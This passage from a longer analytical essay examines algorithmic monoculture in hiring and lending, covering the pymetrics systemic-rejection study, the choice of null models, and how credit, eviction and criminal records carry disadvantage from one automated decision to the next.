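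The proof starts with an algorithm that is no more accurate than the human evaluators. The first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses this algorithm will prefer its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. In the example, this happens when the algorithm is right two thirds of the time. The second condition implies that a firm using its own evaluator does better if its rival also uses one instead of the algorithm. Both firms would therefore be better off at this point if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than they would be with their own evaluators.

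This happens only over a limited range of accuracy. In the example, if the algorithm were right more than 75% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. If it were right less than two thirds of the time, they would not both adopt it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard one, the first condition never holds, and sharing an algorithm does no harm.

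The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The paper shows that sensible choices can add up to a worse result, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) has since extended the analysis to any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private information.

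### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without jobs?

The loss in this model falls on the firms. They hire two of the three candidates whichever method they use, so one person always goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan rely on this point in their defence of monoculture. They argue that, contrary to a common assumption, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. The first firm's choice leaves the pool, so the next firm can hire the runner-up.

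They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire in turn. Assume that every possible ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C misses out when it places her last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, and C misses out in two situations:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), which gives six combinations.
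- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which gives another six.

That makes 12 combinations out of 36. C's chance of going without a job is one third in both cases.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole social group will miss out. If each available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm would certainly exclude the group it ranked there, while a mixture might not exclude any group. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. They see no obvious reason to think either assumption is more realistic. The results for age in Bone and colleagues' experiment suggest a third possibility, that different algorithms are all somewhat biased against the same group, so replacing one algorithm with ten would do little to help that group.

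Random rankings contain no information about who is good at the job. When rankings do contain some, sharing them changes who misses out, even if the number stays the same. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this change in a market where many firms have fewer jobs between them than there are applicants. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. Under monoculture, all the firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under what the paper calls polyculture, each firm has its own independent estimate. Applicants have their own preferences among the firms, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they have now.

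Every firm in this model ends up with the same cutoff, makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above it, and loses some of those people to firms they like better. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if her single estimate is above the cutoff, and under polyculture if the highest of her many estimates is. With enough firms, that highest estimate very reliably indicates her true value, provided extreme errors are rare enough. Polyculture therefore fills the jobs almost entirely with the best applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor.

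Strong applicants have good reason to prefer polyculture. Under polyculture they are almost certain to find a job somewhere, but under monoculture a single bad estimate shuts them out of the whole market, and a weaker applicant with a lucky estimate takes their place. The same number of people go without jobs, but more of them are people the firms would have hired if their estimates had been accurate. This is close to the original complaint about monoculture, and it applies even when the number of jobs is fixed.

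Monoculture has benefits for applicants too. Everyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone with a job has her first choice, while under polyculture many people settle for a firm they like less. Monoculture also gives less of an advantage to people who can afford to send more applications, because under polyculture each application is another chance at a lucky estimate. Peng and Garg note that students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a US college admissions service, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

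Kim and colleagues found the same effects when they put their language models into simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better when all the firms used one model. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with about seven times as likely when firms' preferences were random. Firms that all shared a single model made the worst hires of any arrangement that used language models. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest model from each company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

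### Fixed places and fixed thresholds

Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on firms working down their rankings until they fill a fixed number of places. They agree that it fails under fixed thresholds like those in the three-screen example, but they find such thresholds an odd assumption for hiring because that would imply that using a variety of algorithms creates jobs.

The assumption is much less odd for credit, where a lender can usually make another loan. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If they share a model, all five refuse the same 10,000 of every 100,000 good borrowers, but if their errors are independent, all five refuse only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

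Variety also helps bad borrowers get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of bad borrowers, at least one of five independent lenders will approve 41% of them, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model. Lenders that lost money this way would probably raise their thresholds, and some good borrowers would be rejected again.

The argument also does not apply to eligibility checks for public benefits, at least where the law guarantees support to everyone who qualifies. If several programmes relied on the same fraud score, a person with a mistaken score could lose all her support at once, and nobody else would gain from her loss.

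Hiring can involve both arrangements. The number of jobs may be more or less fixed, but an early screen often has a fixed threshold, and when employers share a screen, it can keep the same people from ever reaching a recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can bring practice and some confidence. They add that firms with the same ranking may all pursue the same few candidates, so some searches fail and jobs stay empty. Because the pymetrics screen had a fixed threshold, Bommasani and colleagues could use the company's records to count the applicants whom every employer had screened out.

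## Has repeated rejection been measured in real hiring?

Bommasani and colleagues were the first to measure repeated rejection in real hiring at scale, in their 2026 study of the vendor pymetrics. Researchers usually can't follow one person through several employers' screens. An employer's records cover only its own applicants. Researchers who send out invented applications can see who gets a reply, but not whether software made the decision. A vendor that screens for many employers has records of the same person's results across them, and pymetrics agreed to share its records.

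The data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Under the agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and remove confidential information, but it could not change or block the findings.

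Each applicant played 12 or 16 of the vendor's online games, 12 of which were the same for every position. The model for each job learned to distinguish the gameplay of the employer's current staff from that of random people in the pymetrics database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the people already in the job, which is only indirect evidence that she would do it well. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below the 0.5 threshold, so a recruiter was unlikely to see them.

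Applicants played the games only once every 330 days. If someone applied to four employers in that time, pymetrics reused her gameplay from the first application for the other three.

### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Pymetrics' own researchers pooled results from many jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap when they pooled their data, with an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. But the US guidelines treat each job separately, so they then analyzed their data job by job.

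They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some significant gaps by chance, so they applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
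|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The low figures for White and Hispanic applicants suggest that the test rarely flags a position by accident. If the flagged positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed. (The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected. That is the share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was 30.7%.)

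The summary uses a hypothetical warehouse job and finance job to show how pooling can hide such gaps. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each. The warehouse model recommends 60% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, while the finance model recommends 35% and 50%. Across both jobs, 47.5% of Black applications and 50% of White ones succeed, an impact ratio of 0.95. In the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.70. The extra recommendations for warehouse work don't help someone who wants to work in finance.

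Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in an interview that they found roughly this pattern in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. But the gaps extended beyond a few extreme jobs. Averaged across positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, not far above the 0.8 threshold. (This is lower than the pooled 0.90 partly because it compares Black applicants with whichever group did best in each position.) Grouping the jobs by occupation still hid most of the problem. A group's ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had very few positions.

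The models never received applicants' names or races, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana guesses that the games pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups. For example, one game measures people's willingness to take risks by having them pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may have good reason to be cautious. She also suspects that the employees pymetrics trained the models on were not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

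The study also does not show that any employer broke the law. An employer can defend a screen that has adverse impact by showing it serves a business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served that need equally well. Many of the applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. However, about 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact.

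*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The company published its position in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which summarizes an audit required by New York City law. In the 2024 data, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the four largest groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for White applicants. Every impact ratio in the summary was above 0.9, and the company concludes that its assessments are fair.

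The models may have improved, since Black applicants had the lowest selection rate of those four groups in the earlier data. But the audit pooled the models, which could have hidden the same kind of gap that pooling hid in the earlier figures. The data agreement also allowed pymetrics to have the researchers' paper describe any repairs the company made, and the paper describes none.

### Counting the people whom every screen rejected

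Bommasani and colleagues calculated the observed rate of systemic rejection as the share of people applying to a given number of positions who received no recommendations. They then compared this rate with the independence baseline.

Let s be the share of applicants that a position recommends, so that it rejects a share 1 − s. If someone applies to k positions that decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

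(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

The baseline is the average of this product over everyone who applied to k positions. For example, if three positions recommend 50%, 60% and 70% of their applicants, the baseline chance that all three reject the same person is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. This is also the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one from each position, are all rejected.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The actual baseline uses each position's own rejection rate, so it differs somewhat from these rough figures, but the observed share with no recommendations was significantly above it for every number of applications.

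The result for four applications is much more reliable than the one for ten because far more people applied to four positions. About 84% of applicants applied only once, 35,712 applied to exactly four positions, and 522 applied to exactly ten. The widely reported 4% for ten applications is therefore about 21 people.

Most of the excess must have come from causes other than employers using the same model, such as different models giving similar weight to the same gameplay. Some employers did share models. 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant scored by one of these twice within 330 days would have received the same score both times. But very few applicants were scored by the same model at different companies.

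The count is by position, so it includes people who applied for several jobs at one company. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so some of these applicants may have been screened by the same model more than once. Separate figures for people who applied to different employers would show more clearly how strongly one company's rejection predicted another's.

### What if the applicants really differ?

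The baseline assumes that all applicants for a job have the same chance of passing the screen. But some applicants are better suited to the work than others, and this alone will push systemic rejection above the baseline.

Suppose each screen rejects half of all applicants with a 60% chance and the other half with a 20% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for five screens is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But all five screens reject 7.8% of the first group (0.6⁵) and almost none of the second, so the overall rate is 3.9%. That is nearly four times the baseline, even though the screens share no vendor, data or model and make no errors in common.

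Differences of that size would be too small to explain the pymetrics results. With ten screens, this population would have a systemic rejection rate of only 0.3%, far below the observed 4%. A small group of applicants with very poor chances would explain the results better. If 12% of applicants faced a 90% chance of rejection at every screen and the rest faced 35%, about 9% would fail every screen when there were four, and 4% when there were ten, close to what Bommasani and colleagues found.

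Some people in such a group might be unsuited to any of the jobs. Others might be capable people who play the games in an unusual way, or who were ill or distracted on the day they played. All of them would add to the excess, but only the capable people would have been wronged.

Applicants also decide how often to apply. Someone who finds a job usually stops looking, so people rejected by the first few screens may be overrepresented among those who apply many times. This could raise the observed rate of repeated rejection even if the screens were independent.

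The existing records might show how much luck on the day affected people's scores. People could play the games again after 330 days, and some presumably did. If their scores changed a lot, luck must have been important, and reusing one set of results would have let one unlucky day affect their applications to every employer they tried. Bommasani and colleagues do not report a comparison of first and repeat scores.

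### The choice of null model

A null model describes how the data would look if the effect under study did not exist. The independence baseline is a very simple null model that gives each position a rejection rate and assumes applicants do not differ. Jo and colleagues show that the choice of null model can determine whether researchers find a monoculture. They studied language models and income predictions, but the same difficulty arises in hiring.

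The analysis of the language-model leaderboards used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to account for question difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers, d for how easy it is and a for how much ability matters. The chance of a correct answer rises with aθ + d. In hiring, positions would take the place of models and applicants the place of questions, so each applicant would have her own chance of passing.

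Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any amount of agreement between screens. For example, three screens have eight possible patterns of acceptance and rejection. A model can divide applicants into eight types, one for each pattern, with every applicant of a type certain to receive its pattern. Once an applicant's type is known, the result of one screen provides no further information about the others, so the screens are independent given the type. This would be true even if all three screens were the same program.

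So the data cannot determine which null model is right. Researchers have to decide beforehand which differences between applicants are acceptable reasons for repeated rejection. They might accept differences in suitability for the job but not an odd way of playing a balloon game. They would then need to measure suitability without using the games.

Another experiment by Jo and colleagues shows what happens without such a measure. They trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which all combine many decision trees and so tend to make similar errors. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, they found little excess agreement, because the method counted people as hard cases if all the forests misclassified them. The excess appeared when they added other kinds of model, some of which classified those people correctly.

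The same thing could happen if researchers estimated applicants' suitability from pymetrics' recommendations. If the games misjudged someone, most models would reject her, and the analysis would record her as unsuitable. The independence baseline errs in the other direction, by treating every real difference between applicants as a sign of monoculture. The effect of sharing a vendor probably lies between the two estimates, but the pymetrics data include no measure of job performance that could narrow the range.

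### Were the invented applicants a fair comparison?

Bommasani and colleagues tried to support their baseline by showing that it worked where employers did not share a vendor. They used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job received eight applications, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively White names. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

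In this experiment, the baseline predicted systemic rejection well. The table shows some of the results. "Rejected" means that the employer did not make contact.

| Applications | Invented applicants | Expected to be rejected everywhere | Rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

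The differences were no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralized algorithmic screening.

The comparison is a poor control because the experiment removed most of the differences between real applicants. Kline and his co-authors wanted to isolate the effects of characteristics such as race, sex and age, so they made the résumés about equally appealing in other respects. If no applicant is much better than another, there is little reason to expect every employer to reject the same one, whether humans or software do the screening.

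An invented applicant's work experience could also differ from one job to the next, because Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as the same person's if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and a few other details, such as membership of an LGBTQ club. A screening program that marked down a particular work history at every company might therefore reject an applicant once and then accept "the same person" with a different history.

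That leaves discrimination as the main possible cause of an excess, but the comparison could hardly have detected it even if every company discriminated against the same group. Suppose every company contacts 25% of White applicants and 23% of Black applicants, roughly the averages in the experiment. Among people who apply to four companies, the systemic rejection rate would exceed the baseline by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

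The experiment also differed in covering only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics jobs went up to director level and many of the applicants lived in other countries. Some of the companies in the experiment probably used screening software too. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little depending on which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that software was not the main reason some companies discriminated more than others.

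A better control would track real applicants across employers that used different vendors or human recruiters. Some excess rejection would almost certainly appear there too, because some people are weak candidates wherever they apply. Subtracting that excess from the excess in the pymetrics data would give the effect of sharing a vendor.

### Running the same people through every model

Pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues also chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run each one's gameplay through 495 models, as if each person had applied for everything. Only 939 of the applicants have results, because the company had changed its systems over the years.

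All 939 would have received some recommendations, and the least successful would have received 52, about 11% of the total. This rules out the simplest version of the earlier example, in which 12% of all applicants face a 90% chance of rejection at every kind of job. But people usually apply for similar jobs, and the models for those jobs may favor similar gameplay. Someone could be rejected for almost every job in her own line of work and still pass the screens for jobs she would never consider.

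For a more realistic test, the researchers linked two models if at least one person had applied to jobs that used both. They assumed that each applicant might apply to any job whose model was linked to one she had faced. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then took random samples of different sizes from each person's set of models and counted how often every model in a sample rejected her.

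The systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1% with 25 models. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The researchers conclude that, to be reasonably sure of one recommendation, an applicant would have to apply much more widely than she might expect.

This test avoids the problem of people who keep applying because they have been unlucky, since the researchers chose how many models each person faced. It still uses a baseline in which all applicants have the same chance, so it shows how strongly rejections are concentrated on certain people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes. There is also reason for caution about the exact numbers, because a single shared applicant was enough to link two models, so the sets probably include many jobs that the person would not want. The 0.1% standard is also very demanding, since 0.1% of 939 people is about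 one person.

Even 25 applications might not be enough, because several positions can use the same model and a recommendation only sends an application on to a recruiter. The records do not show who was interviewed or hired. They also do not show how closely each employer followed the recommendations, although the researchers argue that a "do not recommend" very probably led to rejection. An applicant rejected by every pymetrics screen could still have found work at an employer that did not use pymetrics.

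The results may also differ for other vendors. Most screening software reads résumés, which applicants can rewrite for each job, while pymetrics applicants had to rely on one set of game results for 330 days. That could make pymetrics' rejections unusually repetitive. But different résumé screeners also make some of the same errors, as the experiments with language models showed. Bana told Smith that she knows of no other independent research team with this kind of access to a hiring vendor's data.

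## How does one system's decision become another system's evidence?

The pymetrics models scored applicants only on how they played games, so a rejection by one employer did not count against them at the next. Carry-over occurs when an earlier decision affects a later one. For example, a lender reports a missed payment to a credit bureau, which collects borrowing records. A year later, a landlord's screening software recommends against renting to the borrower because of her lower credit score. The two systems don't have to share a vendor or make the same mistakes for this to happen. One bad outcome can lead to another if it, or something it caused, ends up in the data that later systems use.

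### Two ways for a gap to grow

The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea of cumulative advantage to explain scientific careers, in which early recognition brings resources that make later success easier. Sociologists use its counterpart, cumulative disadvantage, for two different processes.

In one process, a gap between two people grows by itself because a person's current position affects what she gains or loses next. Suppose two people owe $1,000 and $2,000 at 20% interest and pay nothing back. After four years, the gap between their debts has grown from $1,000 to $2,074. In the other process, someone repeatedly suffers small losses because of a lasting characteristic, such as her race or her neighbourhood. If her insurance costs $200 a year more than someone else's, she is $2,000 behind after ten years, although no year's loss caused the next. Clearing an old debt would stop the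 first gap from growing, but making up for past losses wouldn't stop the second, because next year's premium doesn't depend on last year's.

Carry-over does not always make a gap grow. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of refusal if her last application succeeded, and a 40% chance if it failed. One refusal then raises her chance of refusal by 20 percentage points at the next application, 4 points at the second, and 0.8 points at the third. In total, it causes an average of only a quarter of an extra refusal. To do lasting damage, a loss has to cause further losses at least as large as itself, or stay on file for years so that it counts against her each time she applies.

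The communication scholar Oscar Gandy applied the theory to automated decisions. *Coming to Terms with Chance* (Gandy, 2009) argues that using statistical prediction in more and more decisions about people's lives widens the gaps between groups, and that bad luck early in life makes later hardship more likely. Gandy calls the cause rational discrimination, in which an organisation treats some people worse because it expects, based on statistics, to benefit, whether or not it bears them ill will.

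A later essay, *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace* (Gandy, 2011), explains why the organisations are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. The harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone outside the transaction. A landlord who buys a tenant score and the company that sells it both get what they want. Neither loses anything when the rejected applicant has to take a flat further from her job. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the accumulated harm is, or even that harm accumulates more often than it fades.

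### How a record travels

Three kinds of record do much of the carrying in the United States. One is the credit report. Lenders use credit reports in nearly all decisions about consumer loans, and some landlords and employers use them too, according to Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*

Eviction records are another example. Landlords file more than two million eviction cases a year, according to *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2022). In most places the filing itself is a public record, and landlords, employers and lenders commonly look for it in background checks. A tenant can therefore have an eviction record without having been evicted. In New York City, only about 35% of cases over unpaid rent ended with an order to leave. Hearings typically last a few minutes, and about 1% of tenants in the city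 had a lawyer, compared with at least 95% of landlords, so the hearings are unlikely to bring out much of the tenant's side.

Criminal records work in a similar way. *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FBI's index holds records on nearly 97 million people, more than a third of working-age adults. Many charges in court records were dismissed, but a background check can still show them.

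Chien and colleagues use the term "cascading algorithmic bias" for carry-over that passes a disparity from one system to the next. Their main example is the credit score. Redlining, the practice of denying loans to neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, left families with less wealth and weaker credit histories. Credit scores reflect those histories and may then influence decisions about hiring, insurance pricing and housing. Chien and colleagues do not measure how much bias reaches these later decisions, and they say investigators have no good method for doing so. They add that most research so far has tried to repair the biased score itself.

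Mistakes can spread the same way. If a bank wrongly reports a missed payment, the credit bureau stores the error, the credit score reflects it, and a screening company may use that score to calculate its own. The borrower can dispute the payment with the bureau, but as Gandy points out, a prediction from a complex and secret formula is much harder to dispute. Correcting the error at its source also doesn't reverse a landlord's earlier refusal of a rental application.

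A single event can also count twice. Suppose 10% of applicants fall behind on their rent, so the odds are 1 to 9, and suppose a bad mark on a credit report triples those odds. An applicant with such a mark has odds of 3 to 9, which is a 25% risk. Now suppose the landlord buys a tenant score that already includes the mark, then also checks the credit report and triples the odds again, to 9 to 9. He now puts her risk at 50%. Both sources are accurate, but he is wrong to treat them as independent.

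An error can cause the kind of event it falsely reported. A false report of a missed payment might lead a lender to charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which might cause her to actually miss one. Someone who checked her credit report for accuracy would remove the first entry but keep the second, because it is correct.

### Credit history as evidence about tenants

One case that Chien and colleagues cite is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2022). Two Black women in Massachusetts, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, after its scores led landlords to turn them down. The case settled before trial, so what follows is largely the plaintiffs' account.

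SafeRent gives each applicant a score from 200 to 800. The inputs include credit bureau data, credit scores, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and past evictions, but the company does not disclose their weights. The landlord chooses a minimum score with SafeRent's guidance and receives the applicant's score and a recommendation to approve or deny, but not the credit or eviction details behind them. Staff at one property told a lawyer they knew only that an applicant had failed because the score was too low, and they regarded not knowing more as a way of keeping the process fair.

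The plaintiffs' main objection was that the score used evidence about repaying debt to predict whether people would pay rent. Lenders' credit scores estimate the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, but people in financial trouble tend to put rent first. In a 2019 Federal Reserve survey, 45% of those who expected to miss at least one bill expected to miss a credit card payment, while only 23% expected to miss a rent or mortgage payment.

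The objection is stronger for people like Louis and Douglas, who had housing vouchers, which are government subsidies paid directly to the landlord. In Massachusetts, vouchers cover about 73% of the rent on average, and the share rises if the tenant's income falls. SafeRent's formula did not account for vouchers, so it estimated the risk of lost rent for tenants whose landlords would receive most of the rent regardless.

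Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent. After the refusal, she offered references showing that she had paid on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result, but that she was welcome to apply again when she felt the outcome would be different. She ended up in a flat that cost her $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

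Douglas had an eviction on her record, but also 26 years of good history with a previous landlord. She said that the landlord who evicted her had wanted the flat for a relative and that she hadn't been able to move out fast enough. The eviction record was accurate, but a score that counted it as a sign of a bad tenant would have been misleading. Douglas eventually got the new flat after a local housing group took up her case. In the meantime, she had to stay in a building where there had been a shooting.

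A refusal can also do damage without leaving a record. A new voucher holder has 120 days to find a home, after which the housing authority may grant an extension or take the voucher back. Each failed application uses some of that time. A non-profit that joined the lawsuit said it could no longer regularly encourage its clients to try landlords who used SafeRent. This ruled out many homes, because the largest management companies were the most likely to use SafeRent or something similar.

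SafeRent maintained that its scores complied with the law and that landlords made the final decisions. It marketed its inputs as chosen for their statistical power to predict how tenants behave. The plaintiffs' evidence of a racial gap was indirect. They cited national median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers, and inferred that SafeRent's scores must differ too. That is likely, but national medians don't show how large the gap is among voucher holders, who all have low incomes.

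The company agreed to pay over $2.2 million without admitting fault, as Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*. It also agreed to stop including scores in its reports on applicants with vouchers. A lender's use of credit scores is easy to defend, and so is a landlord's wish to hold every applicant to one standard, but using a prediction about loans as a prediction about rent is harder to defend.

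### What happens when a record disappears

Stories like these show that records can follow people, but not how much difference the records make on average. People with bad records often have other problems, such as illness or unstable work, that would hold them back anyway. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the record by studying what happens when it disappears on a fixed date.

Dobbie and colleagues studied the flag that marks a personal bankruptcy on a US credit report. Credit bureaus remove the flag after seven years for people who agreed to a repayment plan, and after ten years for people who gave up their assets. The researchers compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the first group lost its flag. Until then, the groups' outcomes had changed in almost the same way, so a sudden difference would very probably be due to the flag's removal. The study used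 credit records for about 300,000 people and earnings records for about 3.5 million.

The effect on borrowing was large. Credit scores immediately rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of almost half. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points within a year.

The effect on work was close to zero. After three years, the estimated gain in employment was 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out gains of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. This goes against a widespread belief, since 52% of Americans in one national survey said that employers typically use credit scores when deciding whether to offer someone a job.

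To find out why, Dobbie and colleagues compared people whose bankruptcy flags had recently disappeared with similar people who had never been bankrupt. The researchers could still see the bankruptcies, which were no longer visible to new lenders and employers.

| Outcome | People who had never been bankrupt | Difference for people with a hidden bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind on a credit card | 19.3% | 5.2 points higher |
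| Fell behind on a mortgage | 11.7% | 11.1 points higher |
| Still in the same job after three years | 35.2% | At most 0.9 points |

An old bankruptcy is good evidence about whether someone will repay a loan, but almost useless as evidence about how well they will do a job. Employers may recognise this and give it little weight. If so, their good judgement limits how far credit problems carry over into hiring, which would support the view that the worry about compounding is overstated.

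This result may not hold in other cases, for two reasons. The flags were already seven years old, and a fresh default might matter more to an employer. The result also comes from the US, where money trouble is common. In Sweden, Bos, Breza and Liberman found that removing information about defaults raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7%. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a bad credit report is a much worse sign in Sweden because so few people have one. Around 2007, about 21% of US households were late on a debt, while less than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage. But Dobbie and colleagues also examined 11 US states that restricted employers' use of credit checks, and found no effect on employment there either.

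### Criminal records and the problem of timing

Criminal records should be a better example of carry-over into work, because employers care about them. In experiments with invented job applicants, a misdemeanour arrest that never led to a conviction cut the rate of replies from employers by about 4 percentage points. Agan and colleagues also surveyed 505 people with hiring experience. Half said they would not hire an otherwise well-qualified candidate who had faced a misdemeanour drug charge within the past year, even without a conviction.

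The researchers then linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data. Six years after a first misdemeanour charge that ended without a conviction, people were about 6 percentage points less likely to have a job than before the charge. After a first felony conviction, the drop was 10 to 20 percentage points.

Clearing the record did not reverse this. US law stops background-check companies from reporting a charge that did not lead to a conviction once it is seven years old, at least for jobs that pay under $75,000. When people's records became clean in this way, their employment did not change. Maryland applies a similar limit to convictions for low-paid jobs, and employment did not rise there either. In Pennsylvania, a 2018 law sealed millions of charges automatically. People whose charges were sealed did no better than people who missed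 out at first because they owed court fees. (The Pennsylvania result is the least certain of these, because the pandemic began while the state was still sealing records.)

Jobs through online platforms, mostly driving for ride-hailing apps, were an exception. The share of people with such work rose by 0.4 percentage points after seven years, more than doubling. Platforms typically check applicants' criminal records but not their work histories.

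Agan and colleagues think this exception explains the rest. A charge makes someone lose a job or keeps her from getting one. She then has a gap on her résumé, or a string of temporary jobs, and employers hold those against her too. The researchers call this scarring. Deleting the charge then no longer helps, because its effect carries over through her résumé. A résumé screen that marks down long gaps would pass on the effect of a dismissed charge even with no record of the charge in its data.

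This explanation fits the facts, but the study does not test it directly. Some of the original fall in employment probably came from other problems at the time, such as addiction or mental illness, which changing a record would not undo. Employers also care less about old charges. In the survey, only 15% to 25% would have rejected a candidate over a seven-year-old charge that did not lead to a conviction. That could explain why clearing such a charge makes little difference, but it can't explain why people's employment was still low when few employers would still reject them over it.

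Earlier studies found that people did better after their records were cleared. Most of them had asked for this, and people who ask may also be looking harder for work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and Koustas, 2024) examines a Californian county where officials reduced old felonies to misdemeanours, including for many people who had not asked. Employment rose only among those who had probably requested the change.

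If scarring is the main problem, the timing of help should matter a lot, and research on medical debt suggests that it does. Agan and colleagues cite one experiment in which cancelling debts more than a year old had no effect on patients' finances or mental health. In another experiment they cite, hospitals cancelled debts before patients went home, and those patients then used more healthcare. In Pennsylvania, even people whose charges were only about 18 months old when the state sealed them did not clearly benefit. No one has measured the effect of sealing a charge immediately, before an employer can see it.

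All these results concern average employment and earnings. A cleared record might still help someone rent a flat, which tax data would not show.

### Eviction orders and random judges

Collinson and colleagues measured what happened to people when a court ordered them out of their homes, rather than when a record disappeared. Simple comparisons would be misleading because tenants' earnings and credit scores are usually falling well before they get to court. In the year before the case, the quarterly earnings of tenants who went on to lose fell by $337.

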